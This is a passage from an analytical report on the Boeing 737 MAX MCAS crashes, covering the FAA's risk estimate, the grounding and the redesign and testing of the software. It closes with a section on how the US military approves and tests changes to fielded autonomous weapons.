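Yet much of this was apparently within the rules. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing reviewed the certification of MCAS and found no violation in its draft report of February 2019. The rules for updating an old design helped make this possible. They require a manufacturer to examine what it changed and what the change affects, but JATR found that they did not adequately cover the cumulative effect of many changes or how pilots would cope with them. An engineer could approve each change without anyone asking how a failed sensor would affect the whole aircraft and its crew.

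### A procedure for pilots while Boeing wrote the software

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued emergency directive 2018-23-51, which put the procedure for a runaway stabilizer into the flight manual but did not mention MCAS, as FlightGlobal reported. The FAA had already decided that the permanent fix would be a change to MCAS, so it meant the directive only as a temporary measure until that change was ready.

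There were good arguments for relying on the runaway-stabilizer procedure while the software fix was written. The FAA could issue the instruction within days, pilots had already trained for a runaway stabilizer, and the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's second-to-last flight had saved the plane in much the same way. Boeing maintained that pilots did not need to know about MCAS to follow the procedure, because the steps were the same whatever had caused the stabilizer to move.

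But in an ordinary runaway the stabilizer keeps moving, whereas MCAS stopped when the pilot used the thumb switch and started again five seconds later, so a crew could easily believe they had solved the problem. The last step of the procedure was also to move the stabilizer with a hand wheel, which becomes harder to turn as the aircraft speeds up, so a crew who hesitated might be unable to complete it.

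Boeing told airlines about MCAS later in November. On November 27 its officials met the union that represents American Airlines pilots, who were angry that they had learned of the system only after a crash. In a transcript obtained by the House committee, a Boeing official rejected the claim that MCAS depended on a single point of failure, because "the function and trained pilot are part of the system". A union official said of the Lion Air pilots, "These guys didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". The union official had the better argument, because although a pilot can serve as a backup, he is poorly prepared to do so when the manufacturer has left the system out of the manual.

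At the same meeting, Boeing predicted that it would finish the software in "maybe six weeks-ish", which would have meant early January. In its December risk assessment, the FAA expected the fix by July 2019. Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the old software, nearly 150 of them between the two crashes, which brought the worldwide fleet to 387.

Boeing and the FAA also had to agree on how to train pilots for the new software. In January Boeing proposed the lightest level of training, reading material, arguing that the differences in MCAS between old and new 737s did not affect pilots' skills or flight safety. On March 1 the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned Boeing that it was going ahead "at risk", since such training is acceptable only if a pilot who forgets the material is still safe. They scheduled simulator tests for March 13.

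### The FAA's estimate of 15 fatal accidents

On December 3, 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts completed a calculation of what would happen if nobody changed MCAS. They used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), the agency's standard way of putting a number on a hazard in aircraft already in service. The formula, as set out in the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), has three terms:

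fleet risk = expected number of occurrences × P(unsafe outcome, given an occurrence) × severity

For the MAX, an occurrence meant a false high reading that triggered MCAS. The analysts assumed one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly, so the second term was 0.01. They expected an accident to kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. They also assumed the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft.

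The FAA's risk assessment predicted 15.4 fatal accidents and 2,921 deaths over the life of the 737 MAX fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. FAA guidance calls for at least an airworthiness directive when fleet risk exceeds 0.02, and the estimate for the MAX was 770 times that threshold. Peter DeFazio, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten accidents or fewer, as reported in Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019).

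These figures imply how often the analysts expected the sensor to fail. If every accident is fatal and one crew in 100 fails to respond, 15.4 accidents require about 1,540 false readings. The House committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years and Marco Eagle as about 45, but both could be right if each aircraft flies for 30 years and Boeing spreads the deliveries over 15. The 4,800 aircraft would then fly a total of 4,800 × 30 = 144,000 aircraft-years, with one false reading about every 94 aircraft-years.

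For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, that is one false reading in about 280,000 hours, well within the limit of one in 100,000 hours for a major failure. On these figures, the sensor was reliable enough for the rating Boeing had given MCAS, but the rating was wrong.

### The risk of waiting until July

The House committee translated the result into one fatal crash every two years, an average for a fleet of thousands. Over the eight months from the analysis to the end of July 2019, that rate would mean about 0.34 accidents, an alarming number for a fleet in service. But it overstates the risk in those months, because airlines had fewer than 300 MAX aircraft when the FAA finished its analysis.

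A fairer estimate uses the aircraft that were actually going to fly. If Boeing had continued to deliver them at the pace it kept up between the crashes, the fleet would have averaged about 410 aircraft over those eight months and flown about 272 aircraft-years. The expected number of accidents before the fix was due is then

272 × 15.4 / 144,000 ≈ 0.03,

or about a 3 percent chance of another crash. If each aircraft flew for 45 years instead of 30, the figure would be a third lower. This goes a long way toward explaining why an agency that had just predicted 15 crashes let the aircraft keep flying. Most of those crashes lay decades ahead, and Boeing was supposed to replace the software in 2019.

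Even so, 3 percent is a high risk for an airliner, since the accident in question would probably kill more than 150 people. And the estimate holds only if 99 crews in 100 respond correctly. The number of accidents rises in direct proportion to the share who do not:

| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Fatal accidents over the fleet's life | Expected by the end of July 2019 | Chance of at least one by then |
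|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 5% | 77 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 10% | 154 | 0.29 | 25% |
| 25% | 385 | 0.73 | 52% |
| 50% | 770 | 1.45 | 77% |

The FAA's own inputs implied that about three crews would face a false sensor reading before the end of July, so the decision to keep flying was in effect a bet that all three would handle it. The same inputs imply about one false reading between the analysis and the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and at least one occurred. A single event cannot confirm the failure rate, but it gives no reason to think the analysts had badly underestimated how often the sensor would fail. They appear instead to have misjudged how well pilots would handle a false reading.

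The date of the fix mattered too. If Boeing had needed only six weeks from the union meeting, the fleet would have flown about 34 aircraft-years with the old software. Waiting until the end of July would have multiplied that by eight, because the wait was longer and the fleet was growing. The FAA did not approve new software until November 2020. If airlines had kept flying the MAX until then, and deliveries had continued at the same pace, about 14 crews would have faced a false reading. The grounding probably lengthened the work, because it led the FAA to examine the aircraft much more closely, but a shorter review might have let through a worse patch.

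### Where the one in 100 came from

The FAA had very little evidence that 99 percent of crews would succeed. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the analysts expected those crews to carry out the directive and respond within ten seconds. Boeing's test pilot had taken longer than that. When DeFazio asked whether the FAA had known of this test when it issued the directive, the agency's head, Stephen Dickson, did not answer directly but said the FAA had known that an MCAS failure could look like a runaway stabilizer, which pilots train to handle.

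The other obvious evidence was that only one of the two Lion Air crews had recovered. If one crew in 100 fails, as the FAA assumed, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts is about 2 percent. This calculation overstates the case against the assumption, because the FAA would not have been looking at MCAS without a crash, and other crews might have coped with a false reading without anyone noticing. Both crews also flew before the directive existed. But to defend its figure, the FAA would have had to show that a revised manual page had made pilots far more reliable.

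The FAA could have tested this in a simulator. To show with 95 percent confidence that no more than one crew in 100 fails, about 300 crews would all have had to recover, which was hardly practical in December 2018. Ruling out a failure rate of 25 percent would have taken only 11 successful crews. Pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so the real failure rate could still have been higher. But even a small trial with ordinary airline pilots would have given the FAA some protection against the failure rates in the bottom half of the table.

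The weakness went beyond the MAX. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that the National Academies found that TARAM does not adequately describe how uncertain its inputs are, and that the inspector general pointed to a lack of measurable data on human behavior. If the share of failing crews could be anywhere from 1 to 25 percent, the result should be given as a range of about 15 to 385 accidents rather than as 15.4.

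### The decision to keep flying

An FAA review board in Seattle considered the analysis on December 11. In its form, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the board acknowledged that repeated MCAS commands could lead to "possible impact with terrain". It still judged the risk to the fleet "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines received the new software.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, later defended this decision to the House committee. He said that designers count on pilots to do certain things and that the reliance on a single sensor had not seriously concerned him. Dickson, who took over the agency in August 2019, told Congress that the FAA had not really known the root cause of the crash. He also said the agency had believed the emergency directive would be enough, according to Aerospace America. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own risk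 analysis had matched the FAA's and that both had followed the established process.

Boeing's agreement would count for more if its analysts had independent evidence about pilots, since both organizations may simply have made the same assumption. Dickson's point about the root cause is also weak. Investigators took a year to finish their report on Lion Air, but he later acknowledged in writing that the FAA knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. Uncertainty about the rest of the accident was at least as good a reason to stop flying as to continue.

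The House committee accused the FAA and Boeing of gambling with the public's safety. Democratic staff wrote its report, which is sharply worded and gives too little weight to the difference between a fleet of 300 and one of 4,800. But its main criticism does not depend on fleet size. The FAA had assumed a success rate for pilots without good evidence, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft even though it had a test result that cast doubt on that rate.

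The committee also tried to find out who had seen the estimate of 15 accidents. Bahrami said he was not familiar with the details, and the FAA refused to release its internal messages about the analysis. Who saw the estimate matters because, under the process the National Academies describe, only the head of the FAA can ground an aircraft for safety reasons, and no particular TARAM result requires him to. The National Academies considered it critical that senior officials see and understand such results. In February 2019, Bahrami and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio as a "one-off".

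The FAA had options short of grounding the aircraft. It could have required simulator practice with a false sensor reading, named MCAS in the directive, or stopped Boeing from delivering more aircraft with the old software. An alert that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, and the FAA could have required an urgent repair. None of these steps would have made MCAS safe, but each would have reduced either the number of flights at risk or the share of crews likely to fail. They would have cost airlines some money, but much less than a grounding.

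After the Ethiopian Airlines crash on March 10, the FAA required strong evidence to ground the 737 MAX, though the previous December it had accepted an untested assumption about pilots as enough reason to keep it flying. The agency said on March 11 that it had no data to act on, and on the evening of March 12 that its review showed "no systemic performance issues". By then China, Britain, Germany and others had grounded the aircraft. The inspector general later found that the FAA had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled its own staff, according to AVweb.

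On the morning of March 13, Boeing showed Bahrami that the flight paths of the two aircraft were similar. It also told him that a part from the Ethiopian wreckage showed the flaps had been up, so MCAS could have been active. He walked to the office of the acting administrator, Dan Elwell, and said they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA did so at three that afternoon, the same day it had planned to begin simulator tests of the new software.

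## The redesigned MCAS and the checks it had to pass

FAA specialists tried out an early corrected version of MCAS in Boeing's simulators in March 2019, the month of the grounding. They decided that pilots would need classroom instruction on it but no simulator training, according to the FAA's summary of its review. Airlines never received that version. The software that the FAA approved in November 2020 guarded against more failures and came with new wiring and eight new or revised crew procedures. US airline pilots had to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft again.

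### How the new software treats a false reading

The original MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. In the new version, each of the aircraft's two flight control computers compares the readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set period, the software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose that figure so that imprecise sensors and differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft would not shut MCAS down on healthy aircraft. A higher threshold would have let MCAS act on worse data.

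When the readings are closer than that, MCAS uses the middle of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and the value it used the moment before. Suppose the left sensor reads a steady 4 degrees while a fault makes the right one swing between 1 and 7. If MCAS was last using 4, the middle value is 4 every time, so the swings have no effect. This method gives less protection against a constant error too small to trigger the shutdown, such as 5 degrees. The FAA tested errors of up to 5.5 degrees and found the aircraft remained safe.

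MCAS now activates only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack. The measured angle has to fall well below the threshold before MCAS can act again; the pilot's thumb switch no longer resets the system. The angle also has to start low and rise past the threshold after the crew have retracted the flaps. A sensor stuck above the threshold since takeoff never shows that rise, so it should not trigger MCAS even if the comparison of the two sensors failed.

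A single MCAS activation can still move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, as in the original, so Boeing capped the total movement. The software checks how far the stabilizer has moved since MCAS first activated, and turns MCAS off while the pilot can still hold the aircraft level with the control column alone.

On the Lion Air aircraft, one sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The same error would play out very differently under the two versions:

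| Stage of the flight | Original software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| The crew retract the flaps | MCAS reads only the faulty sensor | The computers find the two sensors about 21 degrees apart |
| The next few seconds | MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down for up to nine seconds | MCAS shuts down and caution lights come on |
| The pilot uses the thumb switch | MCAS resets and acts again five seconds later | The stabilizer stays where the pilot puts it |
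| The rest of the flight | The cycle repeats until the crew cut off the electric motor | The crew fly without MCAS, but with a false stall warning |

The new software does not remove all the confusion crews faced before. The control column still shakes to warn of a stall that isn't happening, and the airspeed and altitude shown on one side of the cockpit may be wrong.

MCAS can also still run on a single sensor in one situation. If a sensor's electrical circuit breaks, the aircraft detects the failure and discards the reading, and MCAS uses the other sensor. Several groups, including the British Airline Pilots Association and Turkey's aviation authority, objected to this kind of arrangement when the FAA asked for public comments. The FAA kept it because the second sensor would have to fail undetected on the same flight, and even then MCAS would push the nose down only once. A bird could cause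 that second failure by breaking off the sensor's vane, which makes a counterweight inside drop and produce a high reading.

Other commenters wanted Boeing to remove MCAS. The FAA replied that the aircraft needs MCAS to meet the rules on control forces, but can fly and land safely without it. It compared the aircraft to a twin-engine airliner, which has to meet every rule with both engines running but must also be able to land on one. Boeing could therefore let MCAS switch itself off when its two sensors disagree. If the aircraft had needed MCAS to stay in the air, two sensors would not have been enough, because a computer cannot determine which of two conflicting readings is wrong.

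### The seven safety issues

The FAA identified seven safety issues that Boeing and the airlines had to resolve before the aircraft could return.

| Safety issue | Correction |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | The software compares both sensors |
| MCAS could activate again and again | One activation per high-angle event |
| Repeated activations could overpower the control column | A cap on total stabilizer movement |
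| Crews could not manage the stabilizer and the other alarms together | New procedures and training |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only with an optional gauge | The alert works on every aircraft |
| A rare computer fault could drive the stabilizer | The two flight computers check each other |
| Mechanics installed a wrongly calibrated sensor | An extra check after repairs, and a test of both sensors on every aircraft |

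Boeing had intended the sensor alert to be standard, but tied it to the gauge by mistake. The alert now appears in front of both pilots when the sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. MCAS shuts down at a difference of 5.5 degrees, so a difference of 7 degrees turns it off without triggering this alert, and the crew see only the caution lights.

Boeing also rewrote the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which the FAA had relied on after the Lion Air crash. It now applies when the stabilizer moves continuously "or in a manner not appropriate for flight conditions", which covers the stop-and-start movement that MCAS produced. Crews must memorize a step for controlling airspeed with the thrust levers. The procedure also includes a note that slowing down makes it easier to turn the hand wheel, which the Ethiopian Airlines crew could not move.

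The industry group Airlines for America and the Southwest pilots' union complained that the procedure gave crews too many steps to remember. They proposed merging several steps into one. The FAA rejected the proposal because pilots would still have to do the same things and would be more likely to forget one.

Boeing had first proposed giving pilots only reading material, but they had to train in a simulator. They practiced handling an MCAS activation near a stall, a runaway stabilizer that required them to use the hand wheel, and a falsely high angle-of-attack reading on takeoff.

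The Lion Air fault began when a repair shop miscalibrated the replacement sensor and nobody noticed before the aircraft flew. The revised maintenance instructions therefore require repairers to make a final independent check for such an error. Before each grounded aircraft could carry passengers again, mechanics had to hold its sensors at known angles and confirm the readings, and a crew had to make a test flight. Airlines could previously fly with one of the two flight control computers out of order, but both must now work.

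While reviewing the stabilizer, the FAA and Boeing found that some of its wires ran so close together that a short circuit could have moved the stabilizer. This problem had played no part in the crashes. A 2007 rule requires enough separation to prevent it and had applied to the MAX from the start, so the FAA had certified an aircraft that violated the rule. Boeing rerouted wires in 12 areas. Directive 2020-24-02 required this work, along with the new software, flight manual changes, sensor tests and test flight.

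### The computer fault found in 2019

The FAA asked a Technical Advisory Board to review the redesign independently. Its members came from the FAA, the Air Force, NASA and a Transportation Department research center, and none of the FAA members had worked on the original certification. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), the board reviewed the software package in May 2019 and had no complaints about how Boeing and its supplier, Collins Aerospace, had developed the code. But the board had assumed the requirements given to the programmers were complete, and a deeper safety analysis showed they were not.

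In 2019, certification testers used an engineering simulator to reproduce two faults in the processor and memory of a flight control computer. The stabilizer moved nose-down in a way the FAA considered unacceptable. Comparing the angle-of-attack sensors did not protect against this, because the faults were in the computer itself.

Such a fault was extremely unlikely, and a pilot who reacted in time could deal with it. Boeing had used much the same reasoning to defend the original MCAS. This time it reclassified the faults as catastrophic, so it had to protect the aircraft from them however rare they were. The FAA also adopted a stricter principle for the stabilizer, that safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure.

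In the new design, both computers calculate stabilizer commands from the same data and check each other's output. If one computer's output disagrees with the other's calculation for a total of one second, the healthy computer takes over and blocks the faulty one. MCAS moves the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would travel only about a quarter of a degree in that time.

The cross-check itself needed fixes. On a test flight, a warning light came on because the two computers were using different input data, and Boeing had to revise the software again. Engineers also had to reduce false alarms from another monitor, and they added a new one to protect the data that the change relied on. If Boeing had sent the cross-check to airlines as an urgent patch, airline crews would probably have discovered the faulty warning light.

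### How the FAA tested the fix

The FAA made every finding of compliance itself, whereas it had delegated some to Boeing in the original certification. More than 40 FAA engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff spent a total of over 60,000 hours on the review. But Boeing still produced most of the evidence. The FAA analyzed more than 4,000 hours of the company's flight and simulator tests and conducted about 50 hours of its own.

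Boeing's revised safety assessment combined its analyses of MCAS and the systems connected to it in a single document. Engineers traced how the failure of individual parts would affect the aircraft, and worked backward from dangerous outcomes to find combinations of failures that could cause them.

The advisory board still found gaps in the new assessment. Boeing had not formally analyzed how failures of the spoilers, the panels on the wing that reduce lift, might combine with failures of MCAS. Some of the probabilities in its draft calculations were inconsistent. Boeing also had not explained how its process had missed two earlier design errors, one of which tied the sensor alert to the optional gauge. The board wanted to know because the same weakness might have left similar errors in the new software. Boeing supplied the missing work, and the board accepted it.

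In flight tests, pilots approached and entered stalls with MCAS on and with it off. Test pilots also measured the force needed to turn the hand wheel with the stabilizer much farther out of position than any failure of the new MCAS could put it. Boeing compared these measurements with the force that men and women of different builds could exert on a mock-up. The FAA concluded that pilots did not need exceptional strength to turn the wheel.

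Four airline crews, three from the United States and one from abroad, then flew realistic scenarios in a simulator without anyone telling them what to do. Boeing and the FAA chose seven failures that they expected crews to find hard to recognize or manage:

- a small sensor error, below the 5.5-degree threshold
- a sensor error of 40 degrees
- a vane torn off just after the aircraft began to lift its nose on takeoff
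- a false reading of the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, during an aborted landing
- a false reading of the aircraft's pitch
- a false stabilizer command from a computer with the autopilot on
- the same false command while the pilot was flying by hand

Each crew faced at least four of the seven, partly because the testers did not want them to get used to similar failures. The FAA concluded that the workload was manageable.

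Four crews are far too few to show that almost every crew would cope. Even if they handled all 16 runs guaranteed by the test design, and each run was independent, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 17 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The same weakness had undermined the FAA's decision to keep the aircraft flying in 2018. It mattered much less in 2020, because the crew no longer had to stop a series of dives by the software. The crews were mainly testing whether the remaining alarms and procedures made sense.

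In September 2020, the FAA and the Brazilian, Canadian and European authorities tested Boeing's proposed training at London's Gatwick Airport with pilots of varied experience from several countries. The pilots' comments led to small corrections in the checklist for unreliable airspeed.

Boeing and the FAA completed all 11 tasks that the advisory board required before the aircraft could return to service. The board listed another eight to address afterward, and four of those were still open when the grounding ended. One was for Boeing to develop a long-term solution to help pilots prioritize an alert for disagreeing airspeeds. The board also agreed to leave some minor software problems for future updates.

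The board ran its own tests in a simulator that did not move or reproduce the noise of a real cockpit. The simulator's hand wheel also did not feel like the one in the aircraft, so the board relied on Boeing's flight data for the wheel forces. The board was more independent than Boeing's engineers or the FAA office that oversaw them, but it still depended on material from Boeing.

### Why a six-week fix took 20 months

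Boeing's six-week estimate from November 2018 was for a narrower job, as engineers at first concentrated on when MCAS should activate and reset. They had a version ready for the FAA to evaluate in a simulator by March 2019, a couple of months later than estimated, which is not unusual for software.

Most of the remaining time went into problems this version did not address and proving that the larger redesign worked. After the computer fault, Boeing changed the requirements, and Collins had to revise the software and verify it again. American, European and Canadian officials audited the work in four stages, and Boeing and Collins had to resolve each audit's findings before the next could begin. Boeing did not deliver the final version of its safety assessment until August 25, 2020.

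The FAA published its proposed directive that month and received about 230 comments. It answered them in detail but changed only two checklists, mainly to correct errors and clarify wording. The time wasn't wasted, because the Gatwick evaluation and other work continued during it. The FAA also had to explain publicly why it had rejected the critics' proposals, which lets outsiders check its reasoning more easily than if it had negotiated privately with the manufacturer.

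The grounding gave Boeing and the FAA time to do this work. If planes had kept flying with the old MCAS, every extra month of testing would have exposed more passengers to it, and the FAA would have had a strong reason to accept the March 2019 version of the redesign. That version would probably have prevented a repeat of the two crashes, but airlines would have flown with the computer fault, the wiring problem and less pilot training.

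### Disagreements over the stall warning and a third sensor

Regulators disagreed most clearly about the stick shaker, which can keep giving a false stall warning for the rest of the flight. Pilots' unions and several foreign authorities wanted crews to be able to silence it by pulling its circuit breaker.

In simulators, the FAA had six of its own pilots try to silence the stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker, over 42 test cases. None could reach the breaker while properly strapped in without being seriously distracted from flying. One had to leave his seat and took a long time to find the breaker. In another case, pulling the wrong breaker stopped the shaking but created new hazards that nobody noticed. The FAA decided that pulling the breaker was more dangerous than leaving the stick shaker on.

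The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which cleared the aircraft in January 2021, nevertheless allowed crews to pull the breaker. It also temporarily barred them from using the autopilot for certain high-precision approaches. Canada let pilots silence the false warning too. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), Canada's regulator believed the constant noise and vibration affected pilots' ability to keep flying safely, and required Boeing to add a switch.

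The FAA's tests are good evidence against using that circuit breaker, but they do not show that pilots should have to put up with the shaking. Official guidance on cockpit alerts calls for a way to suppress a false alert that interferes with safe operation. The FAA argued that this alert did not interfere, because it rated the failure as "major", one step below "hazardous". Boeing had given the original MCAS the same rating, with disastrous results. The FAA had better evidence for its rating, including simulator tests with airline crews and the record of similar failures on older 737s. But a switch within easy reach would have met the pilots' concern while avoiding the breaker's risks, and the aircraft returned to service without such a switch.

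The British pilots' association and relatives of people killed on the Ethiopian Airlines flight also argued that two angle-of-attack sensors were too few. They wanted a third source of data, so that the computers could disregard a sensor that disagreed with the other two sources and keep working. The FAA answered that this was unnecessary because the aircraft could fly safely after MCAS had shut down.

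That answer is convincing for MCAS, but a third source would also help with the false stall warning and unreliable airspeed. The FAA treated several such requests as outside the scope of the directive, which covered only the danger from repeated MCAS activations. Fixes made after an accident are commonly limited in this way, because the regulator has to define what was unsafe and improvements beyond that definition have to wait. EASA had secured Boeing's agreement to work on a further angle-of-attack check after the aircraft returned to service.

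Others objected that the 737's cockpit alerts did not meet the standards for a new airliner. The alert system's design comes from older 737s, and the FAA applied special conditions in place of parts of the current alerting rule. The agency argued that the system had proved safe over more than 170 million flight hours on the previous generation of 737s. But that record is weaker evidence of safety during rare combinations of alarms, such as those the two accident crews faced.

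### The improvements left for later

Boeing eventually built the extra check in software, using the aircraft's two existing sensors. Its engineers spent about four hours a day for six months working out the design. They noticed that a working sensor behaves predictably at certain points in a flight, and wrote five monitors to detect deviations from that behavior.

On takeoff, for example, the vane should swing briefly to a high angle as the nose rises, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gathered speed. A sudden high reading combined with a loss of current to the vane's heater suggests that a bird has hit it. If a sensor fails one of these tests, the software blocks its readings or replaces them with a safe default value, and shows the pilots a message identifying which side has failed. The tests address the main weakness of comparing only two sensors, which is that a mismatch doesn't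 show which one is wrong.

Boeing inserted simulated failures during test flights, and its deputy chief 737 pilot reported that the monitors caught them. Engineers also searched several million flight records from two generations of 737s for past sensor failures, and concluded that the new monitors would have caught every one. Boeing did not say how many failures there were or how often the monitors would have rejected a healthy sensor. If the engineers had also used those failures to design the monitors, this would be a weaker test than using new ones.

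Boeing is also adding a switch that lets pilots turn off the stick shaker, as Canada had demanded.

In December 2022, Congress passed a law setting deadlines for these improvements, as FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains. One year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest model, it may approve newly built MAX aircraft for flight only if their design includes the extra angle-of-attack check and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents. Two years after that, airlines may not operate older MAX aircraft that haven't been retrofitted with them.

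Congress tied the deadlines to the 737-10's certification, so each month of delay gave airlines another month to fly the other models without the improvements. The delay was long, and the FAA approved the smaller 737-7 only on August 3, 2026, after requiring changes to its flight-control software, crew alerts and engine anti-ice system (FAA, 2026).

The FAA certified the 737-10 on October 20, completing approval of all four MAX models (Haynes, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*, 2026). The test program took 976 flights and more than 2,060 flight hours (Boeing, *737-10 completes final certification flight*, 2026). Shortly before approval, the FAA had to decide whether a software problem affecting automated navigation during some aborted landings was a safety concern, and concluded that it was not.

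New aircraft must therefore have the improvements from October 2027 and existing ones from October 2029, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA still has to approve the design changes for the other models, and Boeing has to give airlines installation instructions. Some passengers could still be flying on a MAX without the extra check almost 11 years after the Lion Air crash.

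### The record since 2020

When the 737-10 was certified, the only fatal 737 MAX accidents were still the two with the original MCAS. The FAA has also relaxed part of its supervision. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the certificates that clear individual MAX aircraft to fly, but it has since let the company resume.

The absence of another MCAS crash is meaningful evidence that the fix works, because sensors have probably failed often enough to test the new software. The FAA's 2018 analysis implied about one false high reading per aircraft every 94 years of flying. If the fleet has averaged 1,000 aircraft over the six years since the grounding ended, crews would have faced about 64 false readings at that rate. If one crew in ten had failed to handle them, as could easily have happened with the old software, the expected number of crashes would be about six, and the chance of having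 none would be roughly 1 in 600.

The record cannot show that the new design is better than the FAA assumed the old one was. If only one crew in 100 failed, as the FAA had assumed, the original MCAS would have had about a 53 percent chance of getting through those 64 readings without a crash. Knowing how often the new software has detected a faulty sensor and shut MCAS down, and what the crews did next, would be much more informative than counting crashes. Boeing has searched flight records for these sensor failures but has not published the number.

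## How armed forces approve changes to fielded autonomous systems

The FAA could withhold approval of Boeing's new software because the agency neither built the 737 MAX nor needed to fly it. By contrast, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, chooses, buys, tests and uses its own weapons, and judges whether they are safe enough. Separate offices do these jobs, but they all answer to the same secretary.

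### Testing a change and accepting the risk

When a contractor changes a weapon's software, the program office that buys the weapon first checks that the code meets its specification. For a significant change, the service's operational test agency then has ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office Congress created in 1983 to be independent of the buyers, approves the test plans for major programs and reports the results to Congress.

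Tests usually leave some hazards unresolved, and somebody has to accept the remaining risk under the US Defense Department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be and how likely it is over the life of one item, such as a single aircraft. The combined rating determines who must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it.

| Risk level | Example | Who accepts it |
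|---|---|---|
| High | Could kill, and likely to happen sometime in an item's life | The service's top acquisition official |
| Serious | Could kill, but unlikely in an item's life | The executive in charge of a group of programs |
| Medium | Could kill, but so unlikely that it may never happen | The program manager |
| Low | Could cause a minor injury, and unlikely | The program manager |

A representative of the users must also agree to any High or Serious risk, but the standard sets no upper limit on the risk officials can accept. The FAA's 2018 estimate for the 737 MAX works out to about a 0.3 percent chance of a fatal crash over each aircraft's life. The FAA left the decision to a review board in Seattle. On the standard's sample scale the risk is High, so in a military service the top acquisition official would have had to accept it in writing for the aircraft to keep flying.

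Engineers cannot easily estimate how often software will fail, because a coding error may do nothing for years and then cause a failure every time a particular situation arises. The standard therefore rates software by how much control it has and how much harm it could do. Software that could kill, and that nobody can override in time, requires analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, along with in-depth safety tests. If the acquisition program skips some of this work, it must record the risk as High. An armed service can therefore field poorly tested autonomous software without breaking the standard if a sufficiently senior official accepts the risk.

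Once the weapon is in service, a commander can stop using it and a service's engineers can ground an aircraft type, but no outside regulator can order either. Since June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* has also required agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

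The rule makes military sense, because troops should not find mid-battle that a supplier has switched off their equipment or changed how it behaves. But it also means a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault needs permission to act. Waymo restricted its cars the same day one of them drove into floodwater. A military supplier could do the same only if officials could approve the restriction that day.

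### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Unless the weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before the department fields it.

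Under the directive, before approving a weapon for fielding, the officials must confirm that tests have shown its software can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behavior discovered in use. They must also confirm that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data and use that could make it fail. Even if a weapon can be patched, the directive still requires realistic testing before fielding.

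The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* requires further testing after any change to an autonomous weapon that has completed its initial operational tests, to ensure that the change has not degraded critical safety features. The original 2012 version called this a regression test. The 2023 version no longer uses that term, but the testing has the same purpose and must use the "best-available" methods, with automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible.

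Testers must also look for new operating states, which are conditions the weapon can be in, such as searching, tracking or firing. At DOT&E's direction, each new or revised state gets additional tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. The directive does not mention machine learning, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) reads it as requiring new tests when learning changes an operating state.

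This rule suits conventional software better than a neural network. Suppose engineers retrain a drone's image recognition on pictures of a new enemy truck. The drone still searches, tracks and fires in the same order, so it has no obviously new state to test, but it may now mistake some civilian trucks for targets. The general duty to check critical safety features still applies, and the service must monitor whether design changes call for more testing, but both duties depend on somebody recognizing that the retraining matters.

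A changed weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially". The service that owns the weapon normally judges first whether it needs to submit the change, and a working group of officials from across the department advises if asked. Carmakers have similar discretion in deciding whether an update fixes a safety defect, but the public can complain to NHTSA about a car that brakes for no reason, and far fewer outsiders can observe a classified weapon.

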